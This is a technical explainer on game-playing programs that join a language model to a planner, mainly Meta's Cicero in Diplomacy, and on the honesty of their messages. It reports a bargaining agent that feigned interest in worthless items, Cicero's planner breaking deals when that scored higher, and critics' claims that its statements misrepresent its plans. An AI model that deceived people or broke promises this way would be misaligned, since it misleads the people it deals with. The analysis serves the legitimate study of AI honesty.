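# Language Models Paired with Strategic Planners in Game-Playing Agents: Coherence and Honesty of Their Messages

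## Background: negotiation games and the reasons for joining a language model to a planner

Some game-playing programs split their work between a language model and a planner. The language model, called the dialogue model, writes messages to other players. The planner predicts what those players will do, estimates how good each position is and chooses the moves. The best-known example is Cicero, which researchers at Meta entered in an online league for the board game Diplomacy in 2022.

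In such a program, the language model writes the messages and the planner chooses the moves, so the messages may not match the moves. The planner's choice is a plain list of moves, which anyone with access to the program can compare with the messages. This makes the pairing useful for studying whether a machine's statements deserve trust.

### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players control Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The game starts in 1901 on a map of Europe with 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. A player who controls 18 centres wins outright. The more centres a player controls, the more armies and fleets that player can keep. Most games end without an outright winner, either by agreement or at a preset date, and a scoring rule then divides the credit.

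Each spring and autumn turn has two stages. First, the players talk privately in pairs about anything they like, such as this turn's moves, a longer alliance or how much to trust a third player. Their agreements are not binding. Then all players submit their orders simultaneously. A unit may hold its place, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and a fleet may also carry an army across water.

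Support orders make negotiation necessary. A unit attacking a single defender normally fails, because equal strength ends in a standoff. The attacker needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player. Players can seldom make progress alone, so they look for allies, but an ally writes orders in secret and is free to withhold the support.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the 2022 paper on Cicero by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, illustrates this with an exchange between Austria and Italy. Austria proposes working together and asks Italy to support its move into Bohemia. Italy asks for support into Bulgaria in return. Austria agrees and writes that it has already ordered its unit in Serbia to support the Italian unit in Greece into Bulgaria. The matching orders are in shorthand. Austria's army in Vienna moves to Bohemia ("VIE BOH"), and Italy's unit in Tyrolia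 supports it ("TYR S VIE BOH"). If Austria has told the truth, its orders also include the support from Serbia, but Italy cannot see them until it has submitted its own.

### Some terms from machine learning

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to what could come next in a text. Repeatedly drawing from those probabilities produces sentences. The network learns by predicting large amounts of human writing, and further training on a narrower body of text adapts it to a particular use. For Cicero, that text was about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games people played on webDiplomacy.net.

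A policy is a probability distribution over the actions open to a player. For example, it might give a 70% chance that England's fleet goes to the North Sea and a 30% chance that it goes to the English Channel. Imitation learning is one way to obtain a policy. It trains a network on records of human games to predict what the human did. The resulting imitation model is trained to predict moves rather than to win, so it reproduces people's blunders as well as their good moves.

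A value function is a learned estimate of the final score a player can expect from a given position. It lets a planner compare moves without playing the game to its end. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy so that actions that led to a higher reward become more likely. In self-play, the learner practices against copies of itself, so it can play millions of games without taking up human players' time.

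### Deciding what to say and deciding how to say it

Long before Cicero, negotiating programs often used one stage to choose what to say and another to put it into words. Early Diplomacy programs hardly needed the second stage, because they typically exchanged proposals for alliances, peace treaties or particular orders in a fixed code.

Trading agents for the board game Settlers of Catan show the division in a simple form. Players collect clay, ore, sheep, wheat and wood, trade them with one another, and spend them on roads and settlements. Cuayáhuitl, Keizer and Lemon (2015), in *Strategic Dialogue Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to make and answer offers. They represented each offer only by its meaning, so the action "S4C" stood for any sentence that offers sheep for clay. The network chose among 70 such offers and three replies: accept, reject or make a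 counteroffer. Against three rule-based programs it won 53% of games, where an even share would be 25%. A trader whose offers imitated those of human players won 27%.

Keizer, Guhe and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Persuasion Strategies and Deep Reinforcement Learning methods for Negotiation Dialogue agents*, then had such traders play against people and bargain with them in a chat window. In their programs, a game strategy decides what to build and passes this "build plan" to a negotiation strategy, which decides what trades to offer or accept. Some versions attach an argument to the offer, for instance that the trade would let the other player build a settlement at once. Each person played against three copies of one program. People won 18% of games against the trader trained by reinforcement learning and 44% against the one that imitated human trades. These figures come from only 11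 and 9 games respectively, so they are suggestive at most. Planning seems to have mattered at least as much as the talk. With the same persuasive negotiator, people won 70% of games against an older game strategy and 27% against an improved one.

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) instead used one network for both language and strategy. In its task, two players divide a handful of books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which total 10 points, and neither scores if they fail to agree. The researchers collected 5,808 of these negotiations between people and trained a network to predict them word by word. The network wrote fluent English but bargained poorly, averaging 4.7 points to its human partners' 5.8. This is partly because it was trained to predict likely wording. There are fewer ways to accept an offer than to make a new one, so an acceptance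 is often the most likely next sentence, even when the offer is bad.

The first remedy was to have the network practise against a frozen copy of itself and learn from the points it scored. The copy had to stay frozen because when both sides learned, their messages drifted away from human language. The second remedy was a kind of planning. Before each turn, the program generated ten candidate messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the candidate with the best average result. With both remedies, the program outscored people 4.6 to 4.2, but only 57% of negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 77% for the network trained only by imitation. Many people walked away with nothing rather than give in to a partner that kept rephrasing the same demand.

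The better bargainers also feigned interest in items that were worth nothing to them. In one negotiation, only the hats had value for the program. It first asked for the books as well, then conceded them and got all 10 points. Nobody designed this tactic; it emerged from a search for points that did not consider whether messages were true. The program's messages also could not be compared with a separate plan, because it planned by ranking whole messages.

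In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) restored the separation between choosing a move and putting it into words. In their program, a parser reduces each incoming sentence to a "coarse dialogue act" such as propose(price=150). A manager chooses the next act based only on the sequence of acts so far and the item for sale, and a generator turns that act into a sentence. Reinforcement learning then changes the manager without changing how the generator words each act.

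The researchers tested this on haggling over goods from the classified-advertisement site Craigslist, and asked the human partners to rate how reasonably human the other side had been, from 1 to 5. People scored 4.3. When reinforcement learning for a better price worked directly on words, the program scored 1.7, and three sentences made up 82% of everything it wrote. The program given the same training on acts scored 2.8. Separating strategy from wording had protected the language, but the act-based program held to its price so rigidly that only 22% of its negotiations ended in a deal.

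The manager also controls only part of each message. It chooses the type of act and the price, and the generator takes the rest from a store of human sentences. A remark about a television's condition may therefore come from a different negotiation, and nothing in the program checks whether it is true of the television on sale. Any system whose planner gives the language model only part of a message's content has this gap.

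### Why Diplomacy calls for both halves

Diplomacy is harder than haggling over one item because each player must deal with six others, and a single misunderstanding can wreck a joint move. It quickly exposes the weaknesses of imitation. Bakhtin and colleagues describe an imitation model that predicted moves from the board and the conversation. In one position, it gave a probability of about 94% to England carrying an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave the move to Belgium a probability of 85%. In human games, such thanks tend to follow a real agreement and so predict the move well. The model had learned this correlation but not its cause. Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022), the company's announcement of the program, gives a similar example in which a player gets an agent to abandon Paris by expressing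 pleasure that the agent has agreed to leave.

The dialogue model, which imitated human messages, wrote about moves that had never happened and plans that were impossible given the position on the board. It also tended to miscount units and territories by one or two. An ally who receives such a message may ask for an explanation, which is even harder to produce, or may work with another player instead.

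In games where players need partners, self-play without human data can fail differently, by settling on conventions that only copies of the same program share. By contrast, in a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, self-play can in principle find a policy that no opponent beats on average, whether or not the opponent understands it. An earlier self-play program from the Meta team was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in a game with several people, even though nobody could talk, because its moves did not fit what potential allies expected. Language makes this problem worse, because two copies of a program can coordinate in a private code as well as in English.

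Simulated games between programs give a rough idea of what the planner and the language model each contribute. An even share of the score in a seven-player game is 14.3%. A program that only imitated people averaged 4.5% against six copies of Cicero. Cicero averaged 32% against six imitators, and 13.7% when it could send no messages. This last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the number of messages mattered far more than their content against imitators. A version of Cicero with no planned moves to guide its messages and no filters to remove bad ones did no worse (35.5%). These games therefore support having a planner and sending messages, but they do not show that using the planner to guide the messages improves the score.

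### Cicero's result

Cicero joins a dialogue model to a planner. The planner chooses moves for Cicero and for the player it is writing to, and the dialogue model is trained to write messages that fit those moves. The planner uses self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from how people play.

The researchers tested Cicero in 40 games of a "blitz" league on webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October 2022, with five-minute negotiation rounds. Games stopped at the end of the 1908 game year, and each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they held. Cicero's mean score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents. An even split among the seven players, 14.3% each, is a more useful comparison, because the shares in a game add up to 100% and the opponents' mean therefore follows from Cicero's. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of those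 who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played five or more.

The opponents did not know that they were playing against an AI. The site tells its users that it takes part in AI research, but the researchers revealed Cicero's participation only after the study. They expected that players would otherwise try to identify the program and treat it differently. In an earlier experiment without dialogue, some players had looked for the program in order to attack it. No message during the games indicated that anyone had noticed Cicero, though one player mentioned a suspicion in a chat afterwards. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the short time limit helped Cicero go undetected, since hurried people also make odd mistakes. Because of the secrecy, the results show how people respond to Cicero's promises when they believe a person made them, but not how far they would trust a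 known machine.

The result is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do. Cicero's dialogue model had 2.7 billion parameters and was used for a single game, and general-purpose language models have since far surpassed it. But Cicero remains the most fully documented pairing of a dialogue model with a planner. Meta released the code, and the paper's long supplement lists the program's models, describes their inputs and training, and reports many of the program's failures.

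### Four questions about honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues call Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to, a description that later critics dispute. The description is hard to judge partly because "honest" covers at least four questions, and their answers can differ for the same message. Austria's assurance to Italy about the support from Serbia is a convenient test case.

Austria's message is sincere if the Serbian order is on Austria's list of planned orders when Austria sends it. With a program like Cicero, we can check this by looking at the list.

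A speaker may break a promise that was sincere when made, because talks continue afterward and Cicero recomputes its plan each time it sends or receives a message. Austria could make Italy a sincere promise in the second minute, hear from Turkey in the third and break the promise in the fourth by dropping the Serbian order.

A message can leave the hearer with a false belief without containing a false statement. The program that asked for worthless books made an offer, which is neither true nor false, but the offer gave its partner good reason to think that the program wanted them.

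A speaker can send a sincere message and keep the promise in it, yet still leave out something relevant. For example, Austria might order the support into Bulgaria exactly as promised but not mention that it is about to send an army into Venice, which Italy would want to know.

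## Plan: how the planner predicts the other players and chooses a move

Whether Austria's message about the Serbian unit is sincere depends on the orders Austria plans to give. In Cicero, the planner produces these orders, and Cicero plays the latest version when the turn ends.

On each pass, the planner gathers a few dozen plausible actions for every player. An action is a full set of orders, one for each of the player's units. The planner predicts how likely each of the other players is to choose each action, given the board and the conversation. Then it combines these predictions and picks the action for Cicero that does best against them.

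### Candidate actions and the anchor policy

Much of Cicero's planner comes from *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which shares many authors with the Cicero paper. It deals with "no-press" Diplomacy, the version in which players may not talk. According to the paper, a unit has 26 legal orders on average, so a player with only five units can choose among some 12 million actions.

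The planner cannot evaluate millions of actions, so it keeps 35 for each player. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a later program that handles the same problem by having a language model make its decision in a sequence of smaller steps. The paper claims that the program plays better than Cicero after training on 1.5% as much data, although that data came from other programs' searches.

Cicero's planner uses an imitation model to find and rank the 35, and the model's predictions serve as the anchor policy. According to the Cicero paper, Bakhtin and colleagues started with a language model they had already trained on Diplomacy messages and trained it further to write players' orders as text. Its input includes the conversation, the board and recent moves. It predicts every player's orders from one player's point of view, because players see only the messages they send or receive. England, for example,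 can see its own messages to Austria but not Austria's messages to Italy.

The planner draws 30 actions for each player from the anchor policy, which is slow and can miss unusual moves that are better than what people normally play. The planner therefore also draws up to 1,024 actions from a faster policy, which was trained through self-play and ignores dialogue, and keeps the 30 that this policy rates most likely. The anchor policy then scores all 60 actions, and the planner keeps the 35 with the highest anchor probabilities. The planner can therefore discard a strong move before estimating its value if people almost never make that move after similar dialogue.

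The planner starts from the anchor probabilities and adjusts them for what each player stands to gain. The anchor probabilities are already predictions, and a simpler program could use them unchanged. However, they come from an imitation model, which repeats human blunders and can be misled by a false message of thanks, as with England's convoy to Belgium.

### Weighing expected score against human habit

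The adjustment uses an algorithm called piKL, which comes from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. It assumes that every player wants a high score but also tends to play as people usually do in that situation. Each player picks the policy π that maximises

U(π) = u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

Here τ is the player's anchor policy, and u(π) is the player's expected final score from following π while the others follow their predicted policies. Scores are shares of the game's points, so a score of 0.20 is 20% of the points.

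KL(π ‖ τ), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from τ. It is the sum, over all actions a, of π(a) times the natural logarithm of π(a)/τ(a). The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows when π often chooses actions that are rare under τ. The anchor strength λ sets how large the penalty is for departing from the anchor.

If the other players' policies stay fixed, the policy that maximises U has a simple form:

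π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

Q(a) is the expected score from action a, exp is the exponential function, and ∝ means that the planner scales the results to add up to 1. The formula starts from how people usually play and shifts probability toward actions with higher expected scores.

An invented example shows how strongly the prediction depends on λ. Suppose Cicero plays Austria and has made a deal with Italy. Given the conversation, the anchor policy assigns a probability of 0.9 to Italy keeping the deal and 0.1 to Italy breaking it. Italy's expected score is 0.20 if it keeps the deal and 0.26 if it breaks it. The weights from the formula are 0.9 · exp(0.20/λ) for keeping the deal and 0.1 · exp(0.26/λ) for breaking it. The odds of a break are the second weight divided by the first, or (0.1/0.9) · exp(0.06/λ).

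| λ | exp(0.06/λ) | Odds of a break | Predicted chance of a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.22 | 0.14 to 1 | about 12% |
| 0.03 | 7.39 | 0.82 to 1 | about 45% |
| 0.001 | about 10²⁶ | overwhelming | nearly 100% |

At λ = 0.3, the prediction stays close to the anchor policy's 10% because the gain from breaking hardly matters. At λ = 0.001, the conversation has little effect on the prediction. In general, if one action's expected score is higher than another's by λ, the formula multiplies the odds of choosing the first over the second by e, or about 2.7.

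In a real game, the other players' policies change too. What Italy gains by breaking the deal depends on what Austria does, and Austria's best move depends on Italy's. The planner therefore works in rounds. In each round, it applies the formula to the current predictions and averages the result with those of earlier rounds, so in round 10 the new result has a weight of one tenth. Jacob and colleagues prove that this process converges to an equilibrium, where each player's policy is the best available given the other policies and the penalty for departing from the anchor.

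Jacob and colleagues also tested how well the method matches human play. In no-press Diplomacy, a planner with λ = 0.1 predicted people's orders about as accurately as the imitation model did, and its score was 1.4 times as high. With λ = 0.001, the planner beat searches without an anchor in both accuracy and score. Two programs from earlier self-play research predicted only 29% and 38% of orders correctly.

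In Diplomacy, planning did not clearly predict people's moves better than imitation did, but it led to better play at the same accuracy. In chess, planning improved prediction too. A tree search with a similar built-in penalty raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points for players rated around 1100 and by 1.1 points for players rated around 1900. These gains are small, but the larger gain for stronger players fits the idea that they look further ahead, so a model of them has to do some planning as well.

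### A population of player types

With a single λ, the planner would model every opponent as equally attached to habit. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues replaced it with a range of values in a variant called DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL). Each value represents a type of player. A player with a high λ mostly does what people usually do after such a conversation, while a player with a low λ takes the better-scoring move even if it is unusual. Because an opponent's type is unknown, the planner draws a value at random in each round.

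Cicero's planner draws from six equally likely values between 0.001 and 0.3, each about three times the one before. In the example of the deal with Italy, the six predictions average to a 62% chance that Italy breaks the deal. If Italy stood to gain only 0.006 instead of 0.06 by breaking it, the average would be about 32%. Both figures are well above the anchor policy's 10% because some of the values represent players who would break a deal for very little.

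Bakhtin and colleagues used such a wide range so that Cicero would favour moves that work well whether or not the other players do what their messages imply. During play, Cicero does not separately judge whether an incoming message is a lie. Italy's promise raises the anchor probability of the promised move, and the formula then lowers that probability if Italy would do better with another move.

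Two adjustments to λ make the predictions more like human behaviour. The researchers had noticed informally that people seem less sensitive to a given difference in expected score when a position is volatile. The planner therefore estimates how much a player's prospects could swing before the next movement turn, and raises λ when the swings are large. Doubling the typical swing roughly doubles λ. In the example, this would raise the middle row's λ from 0.03 to 0.06 and lower the predicted chance of a break from 45% to 23%. The planner also multiplies λ by ten on the first turn of the game, when people choose among many openings of similar value. This makes both its predictions and Cicero's own openings varied in the way human openings are.

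### One opponent at a time

In no-press Diplomacy, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues could run DiL-piKL for all seven players at once. Cicero cannot do this because its game includes private conversations. If Cicero is playing Italy and discusses a move to Venice with Austria, its prediction for France should not change, because France hasn't heard about it. Other players also make agreements that Cicero cannot see. For example, Germany may have promised to support France into either the Ruhr or Munich, and France will move to whichever one Germany is supporting.

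The planner therefore pairs Cicero with one other player at a time and runs 256 rounds for each pair. In each round for Cicero and Austria, for example, the planner draws a λ for each of them and samples each one's action from the policy that matches that λ. The faster policy from self-play then supplies actions for the other five players that fit those two actions. The planner works out the resulting position, and the value function estimates the final scores that Cicero and Austria could expect from it. The planner uses those estimates to update Q for the next round.

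The result is a predicted policy for Austria that depends on Austria's conversation with Cicero but not on Cicero's conversations with anyone else. The planner predicts policies for the other five players in the same way. According to Meta AI, the planner also predicts what the other players think Cicero will do. This matters because Austria's best move depends on what Austria expects from Cicero.

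Six separate predictions do not show which actions go together. Suppose France is equally likely to move to the Ruhr or Munich, and Germany is equally likely to support a move to either. If the planner treated the two choices as independent, it would expect Germany to support the wrong move half the time. In a real game, the two players have probably talked, so their choices are more likely to match.

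To correct for this, the planner draws 1,000 combinations of actions from the separate predictions. It weights each combination by its probability divided by the probability it would have if the players acted independently. Both probabilities come from the faster self-play policy, which can estimate how likely several players' actions are together as well as individually.

Suppose the self-play policy gives each of the two matching combinations a probability of 0.45 and each of the two mismatches 0.05. Independent choices would give each of the four a probability of 0.25. A match then has a weight of 0.45/0.25 = 1.8, and a mismatch has 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. After reweighting, Germany supports the right move 90% of the time. The weighted sample is the planner's joint prediction of what the other six players will do.

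### Choosing Cicero's own action

For Cicero itself, the planner picks the action a that maximises

u(a) + 0.003 · log τ(a)

Here u(a) is Cicero's expected score if it plays a against the joint prediction. The anchor probability τ(a) is the imitation model's estimate of the probability that a person in Cicero's place would play a after the same conversations. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the second term penalizes unusual actions.

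The penalty is small. An action with an anchor probability of 0.9 loses 0.0003 of expected score, and one with a probability of 0.1 loses 0.0069. The anchor can change the choice between two such actions only if their expected scores are less than 0.7 percentage points apart. If Cicero were in Italy's position in the example, breaking the deal would score 0.253 under the rule and keeping it just under 0.200. Cicero would therefore break the deal, which affects how far anyone can rely on its promises.

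The weight of 0.003 is close to the second lowest of the six values that the planner uses to predict other players. A good prediction must account for people's mistakes, but Cicero does not need to repeat them. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted the conversation to affect Cicero's predictions of others more than its own move, so that Cicero could depart from the usual human choice when that choice was poor.

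The low weight also relies on the other players not knowing what type of player Cicero is. In the pairwise rounds, the planner draws Cicero's λ from the full range, because an opponent would have no reason to expect a particularly low value. This is reasonable in an anonymous league, but if the other players knew which player was Cicero, they could learn that it departs from human habit more readily than most people do, and the planner's assumption about what they expect would be wrong.

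Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues used the same arrangement in their no-press program, Diplodocus, which predicted the other players' moves with a range of λ values and, after the first turn, chose its own with λ = 0.0001. They tested two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, where each game had one program and six people. The two versions averaged 27% and 26% of the score in 50 games each. A program trained against pure imitators averaged 23%, and one trained by self-play without human data averaged 13%, slightly less than an even share.

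The tournament was too small to show whether Diplodocus was stronger than the program trained against imitators. The gap was clearer in games among a varied group of programs, where the two Diplodocus versions scored 29% and 28% and the other program scored 18%. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues suggest that training against pure imitators teaches a program to rely on mistakes that real people seldom make. Three expert players reviewed tournament games without knowing which program was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with. A low λ for its own moves evidently did not make Diplodocus look like a bad partner, though it had no promises to break in no-press games.

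### How much the conversation changes the plan

Bakhtin and colleagues show the effect of messages using a position in which Cicero plays France and is fighting England. Cicero has just suggested that they end the fight so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. The researchers tried three different replies from England and compared the resulting plans.

In one version, England agrees to leave the English Channel if France pulls its fleet back to the North Atlantic. The planner then puts the chance that England will withdraw at 85%, pulls the French fleet back, and begins to move armies away from the coast. In another version, England replies that it cannot trust France after they have fought all game. The planner puts the chance of an English attack at about 90%, keeps the armies on the coast, and sends the fleet to attack Edinburgh.

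In the remaining version, England agrees to leave the Channel, but only if French armies also leave Kiel and Holland. The planner pulls the fleet back but keeps the armies where they are, because withdrawing them would expose France too much. A friendly message therefore changes Cicero's plan only as far as the value estimates support the change, a check that an imitation model alone would lack.

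In the league games, Bakhtin and colleagues compared the orders Cicero submitted with those it would have submitted at the start of each turn, before any messages. They counted how many times per game Cicero and another player supported each other's units in moves that took place. The count was 2.1 with the early orders and 2.6 with the final ones, so conversation helped Cicero coordinate. People still coordinated more with one another, averaging 3.5.

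Simulated games suggest that a program benefits somewhat from reading messages even when it cannot send any. The silent Cicero that averaged 13.7% against six imitation agents still used incoming messages in its planning. When its planner ignored them, it averaged 10.8%. This is only weak evidence, because the difference is less than twice its standard error.

Planning also had to be fast because the league's rounds lasted five minutes. Cicero needed 10 to 30 seconds to produce a message on a machine with eight graphics processors. The researchers assigned a separate machine to the conversation with each player, and one more to keep Cicero's orders up to date. Only a message from Italy could interrupt the machine that was writing to Italy. If a message from Turkey changed Cicero's orders, the message to Italy could still be based on a slightly older plan. Anyone checking a message from those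 games against Cicero's plan therefore has to decide which machine's plan to use.

### Training the value function

All of these calculations depend on the value function, which supplies the expected scores. Records of human games are poor training data for it. Bakhtin and colleagues had only about 100,000 final results, and a game's final result is a very noisy measure of the value of a single mid-game position. Self-play supplies far more games, but a position's value depends on what the players will do next, so if the programs have drifted away from human conventions, their estimates can be badly wrong for games with people.

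The researchers therefore used self-play with an anchor, an imitation model of human play that stayed the same throughout. On each turn of a practice game, the program computed an improved policy for the players, with λ fixed at 0.03. It then looked one turn ahead to estimate each player's expected score, stored the policy and the estimates, and drew an action from the policy to continue the game. Meanwhile, other processes trained the policy and value networks on the stored results and supplied the updated networks to later games.

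*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) applies a similar method to driving. It trains policies through 20 billion steps of self-play and penalizes them for departing from a fixed policy that imitates human drivers. The penalty uses the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(τ ‖ π), so it is largest when the trained policy rarely does things that people often do.

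Cicero's practice games had no messages, because simulating the conversations would have taken an extremely large amount of computation. The anchor partly compensated for this. It took no messages as input, but it was trained on games in which people did talk, and it predicted the actions of all seven players together. It could therefore learn that a German support order and a French move tend to match, even though its input did not include the messages in which the players agreed on them.

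Ordinary piKL would lose this information because it has a separate anchor for each player. For self-play, the researchers designed a variant called CoShar piKL (correlated and shared piKL), which uses one anchor for all the players' actions together. The probability of a combination of actions is proportional to its anchor probability times exp(S/λ), where S is the sum of each player's expected score for their own action in the combination. Because 35 actions for each of seven players give more than 60 billion combinations, the researchers used an approximation that repeatedly draws a sample of combinations and moves the policy a small step toward the improved one.

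The shared anchor helps when opponents coordinate. Against six imitation agents that coordinated their moves, a program averaged 55% with Cicero's value function, 47% with a self-play value function that treated players as independent, and 46% with the better of two value functions based only on human games. Among programs that did not coordinate with one another, the value function that treated players as independent did better than Cicero's, averaging 26% to 22%.

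The researchers also tested the complete program, with its messages, in simulated games. When they gave Cicero a value function learned only from human games, its average against six imitation agents fell from 32.0% to 25.8%, a drop of more than twice its standard error. Against six copies of the normal Cicero, the version with the weaker value function averaged 8.2%, well below an even share.

Leaving dialogue out of training also limits what the value function can measure. Its input covers the board and recent orders, so its estimates can reflect that Italy attacked Austria last turn, but not that Italy had promised not to. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in the planner, which models how messages affect the current turn's moves but not how they affect a relationship over the rest of the game. When the planner compares keeping a deal with breaking it, the expected scores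 therefore include no separate penalty for breaking it.

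## Intent: the planned moves that steer each message

Cicero's planner steers the dialogue model through an "intent", a list of orders for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. In a simple example from Meta AI, Cicero plays France and the intent includes England supporting a French move into Burgundy. The dialogue model might then generate this message to England: "Are you willing to support me into Burgundy this turn?"

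### What an intent contains

Bakhtin and colleagues define the intent of a message as the most likely set of actions that its sender and recipient will take if neither says anything more. It covers the current turn and later ones, up to and including the next turn in which units move. It includes the recipient's orders because a message in Diplomacy is usually an attempt to influence what somebody else does.

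The dialogue model learns the distribution p(y | x, z), where y is the message, z is the intent, and x is everything else the model receives, mainly the conversation, the board and recent orders. During a game, x comes from the game and z from the planner. The planner can change what the dialogue model writes in the same situation by changing z.

Cicero's intent contains only orders, whereas a person's intention usually has a reason and often a condition. Austria might mean to support Italy because it fears Turkey, and only while Italy stays out of Trieste. Cicero's intent is also not a promise, since the recipient never sees it and the message may mention only one of its orders. It doesn't represent a belief about what the recipient will do, either. The planner's forecast gives a probability for each of the recipient's likely actions, while the intent contains just one action for the recipient,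 which may not be the most probable.

For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran games between Cicero and people. They wanted to know what each player had planned before talking. They could take Cicero's plans from the program but had to ask the people to write theirs down.

Bakhtin and colleagues steered messages with orders for two reasons. The planner can pick moves that benefit both players and have the dialogue model propose them, and the dialogue model no longer needs to work out which moves are legal or sensible. The researchers also considered intents that would single out a few orders, include a third player's moves or set a tone. They rejected these because richer intents are harder to identify in human messages, harder for the planner to choose and more likely to give the dialogue model inputs unlike those in its training.

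### Labelling human messages

To learn how intents relate to messages, the dialogue model needs examples that pair the two. The webDiplomacy records contain messages and orders, but nobody had recorded what each message was meant to achieve.

The orders that the two players submit at the end of the turn can differ from the plans in their messages, because players often change their plans after further messages and some players lie. Labeling each message with those orders would be easy, but it would pair some messages with plans they don't match. For example, if England promises to support France's army from Belgium into Holland and then attacks Belgium, the promise of support would be labeled with the attack. From enough such pairs, the dialogue model would learn to promise support when the plan is to attack.

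Bakhtin and colleagues instead trained an "intent model" to predict players' orders from their conversations, and used its predictions as labels. To label a message, they cut the conversation off at that point, so that later changes of plan could not affect the result. Then they added two invented messages, one from each player, reading "I've entered those orders." These made it look as if the two had just agreed, which pushed the prediction toward whatever the last real message proposed. To predict the recipient's orders, they gave the model only the conversation between the two players, as if the recipient were coordinating with nobody else.

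The intent model still had to learn from human games, in which a promise of support sometimes comes before an attack. The researchers wanted its predictions to follow what players said, so they removed turns in which somebody had probably lied. They had no list of lies to work from. They used a language model to estimate how likely it was that one player would accuse another of lying at the start of the next turn. The "lie score" of a turn is

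L(s_t, D_t) = max over i, j of Σ P_{i→j}(m | s_{t+1}, D_t), summed over all messages m in M

M is a set of complaints such as "you lied to me last turn". D_t is the dialogue of turn t, and s_{t+1} is the situation at the start of the next turn, when everyone can see the orders. P_{i→j} is the probability that player i sends player j a given message. The sum is the total probability that i complains to j, and the maximum selects the pair of players for whom this is most likely. A turn can score highly even if nobody complained in the actual game.

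The researchers removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores and trained the intent model on the rest, which they called the "truthful" subset. They chose the 5% cut-off, so it does not measure how often people lie in Diplomacy. The score is also a rough guide to lying. A player who made a sincere promise and later changed plans would probably draw the same complaint as a liar, so the score detects both. It is less likely to detect a lie that the orders do not expose, such as a false report of what Turkey said in private.

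To test the labels, the researchers wrote down the orders expressed in each of 194 messages. For example, "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" expressed an order for the army in Munich to move to Burgundy. They then counted how often the predicted actions included those orders, adding one improvement at a time.

| Intent model | Predictions that include the expressed orders |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 77% |
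| Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy messages | 87% |
| With the invented agreement messages as well | 93% |
| Trained on the truthful subset as well | 97% |

Most of the improvement came before the researchers removed any suspected lies. Removing them added four percentage points, or about eight messages in a test of this size, so it is uncertain how much this step helped. The test also covers only part of each label, because a label contains orders for every unit of both players, while a message usually mentions one or two.

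### What the dialogue model learns from the labels

With these labels, England's false promise to France should carry the same intent as a sincere promise in the same words, with England supporting the move into Holland. The dialogue model therefore has little chance to learn that people say one thing while planning another. It learns to put the intent it receives into words, so if that intent contains Cicero's real plan, the message should be sincere.

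Cicero's developers say that the intent steering each message contains its real plan. One of them, Noam Brown, answered questions on Reddit in December 2022 through the team's account, MetaAI_Official. He wrote that Cicero "always inputs the action it actually intends to take", but that it might withhold details from a player it had chosen to attack.

The researchers trained Cicero's dialogue model on messages from all the games with dialogue, setting aside only 20,563 for validation. Its training data therefore included people's lies, with labels that matched what the liars had said. Accounts of Cicero often give a simpler explanation, that the dialogue model learned only from honest messages. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey that disputes Cicero's honesty, says that its developers trained it "on a 'truthful' subset of the dataset". The phrase comes from the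 Cicero paper, where it describes the training of the intent model, which Cicero does not use during games.

A dialogue model trained in this way can write a convincing promise of support whenever the intent contains support, even if the planner has chosen a different move, in which case the promise would be a lie. Cicero's honesty therefore depends on the researchers' decision to give the dialogue model the real plan, and on how closely the model follows it.

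The second condition does not always hold. Bakhtin and colleagues report that messages sometimes contradict their intents, and added filters to catch those messages. Jonathan May, who worked on the study by Wongkamjan and colleagues, is much more critical. In an Information Sciences Institute article, he calls what Cicero says "not reflective of what it's actually doing".

### Choosing an intent during a game

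Cicero's own part of the intent for the current turn is the action the planner has already chosen. Bakhtin and colleagues have the planner commit to a single action so that Cicero's messages and behaviour stay consistent.

Cicero has to choose the recipient's part of the intent, because the planner forecasts several actions the recipient might take. It compares that forecast with the output of an "imitation intent model", which predicts the intent of the next message a person would send in the conversation. An action qualifies if, in both the forecast and the model's prediction, it is at least a tenth as likely as the most likely action. Cicero then picks the qualifying action that gives Cicero the highest expected score, assuming it carries out its own planned orders.

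Because piKL accounts for both habit and expected score, an unusual action can still qualify if it would benefit the recipient, so Cicero can propose a better move than the recipient had in mind. The imitation intent model excludes proposals that people would be unlikely to make, which also keeps the dialogue model close to the kinds of messages it was trained on. If no action passes both tests, Cicero uses the imitation intent model's most likely action.

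The planner chooses orders only for the current turn. The imitation intent model fills in the later ones, taking the current orders as given. Bakhtin and colleagues did this to save time, and because the future position is too uncertain for careful planning to help much. As a result, when Cicero says what it will do next spring, the planner hasn't chosen those orders, so there is no decision to check the statement's sincerity against. The orders behind the statement come from a model trained on the labels, so they reflect what people tend to say they will do.

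### From the board to a message

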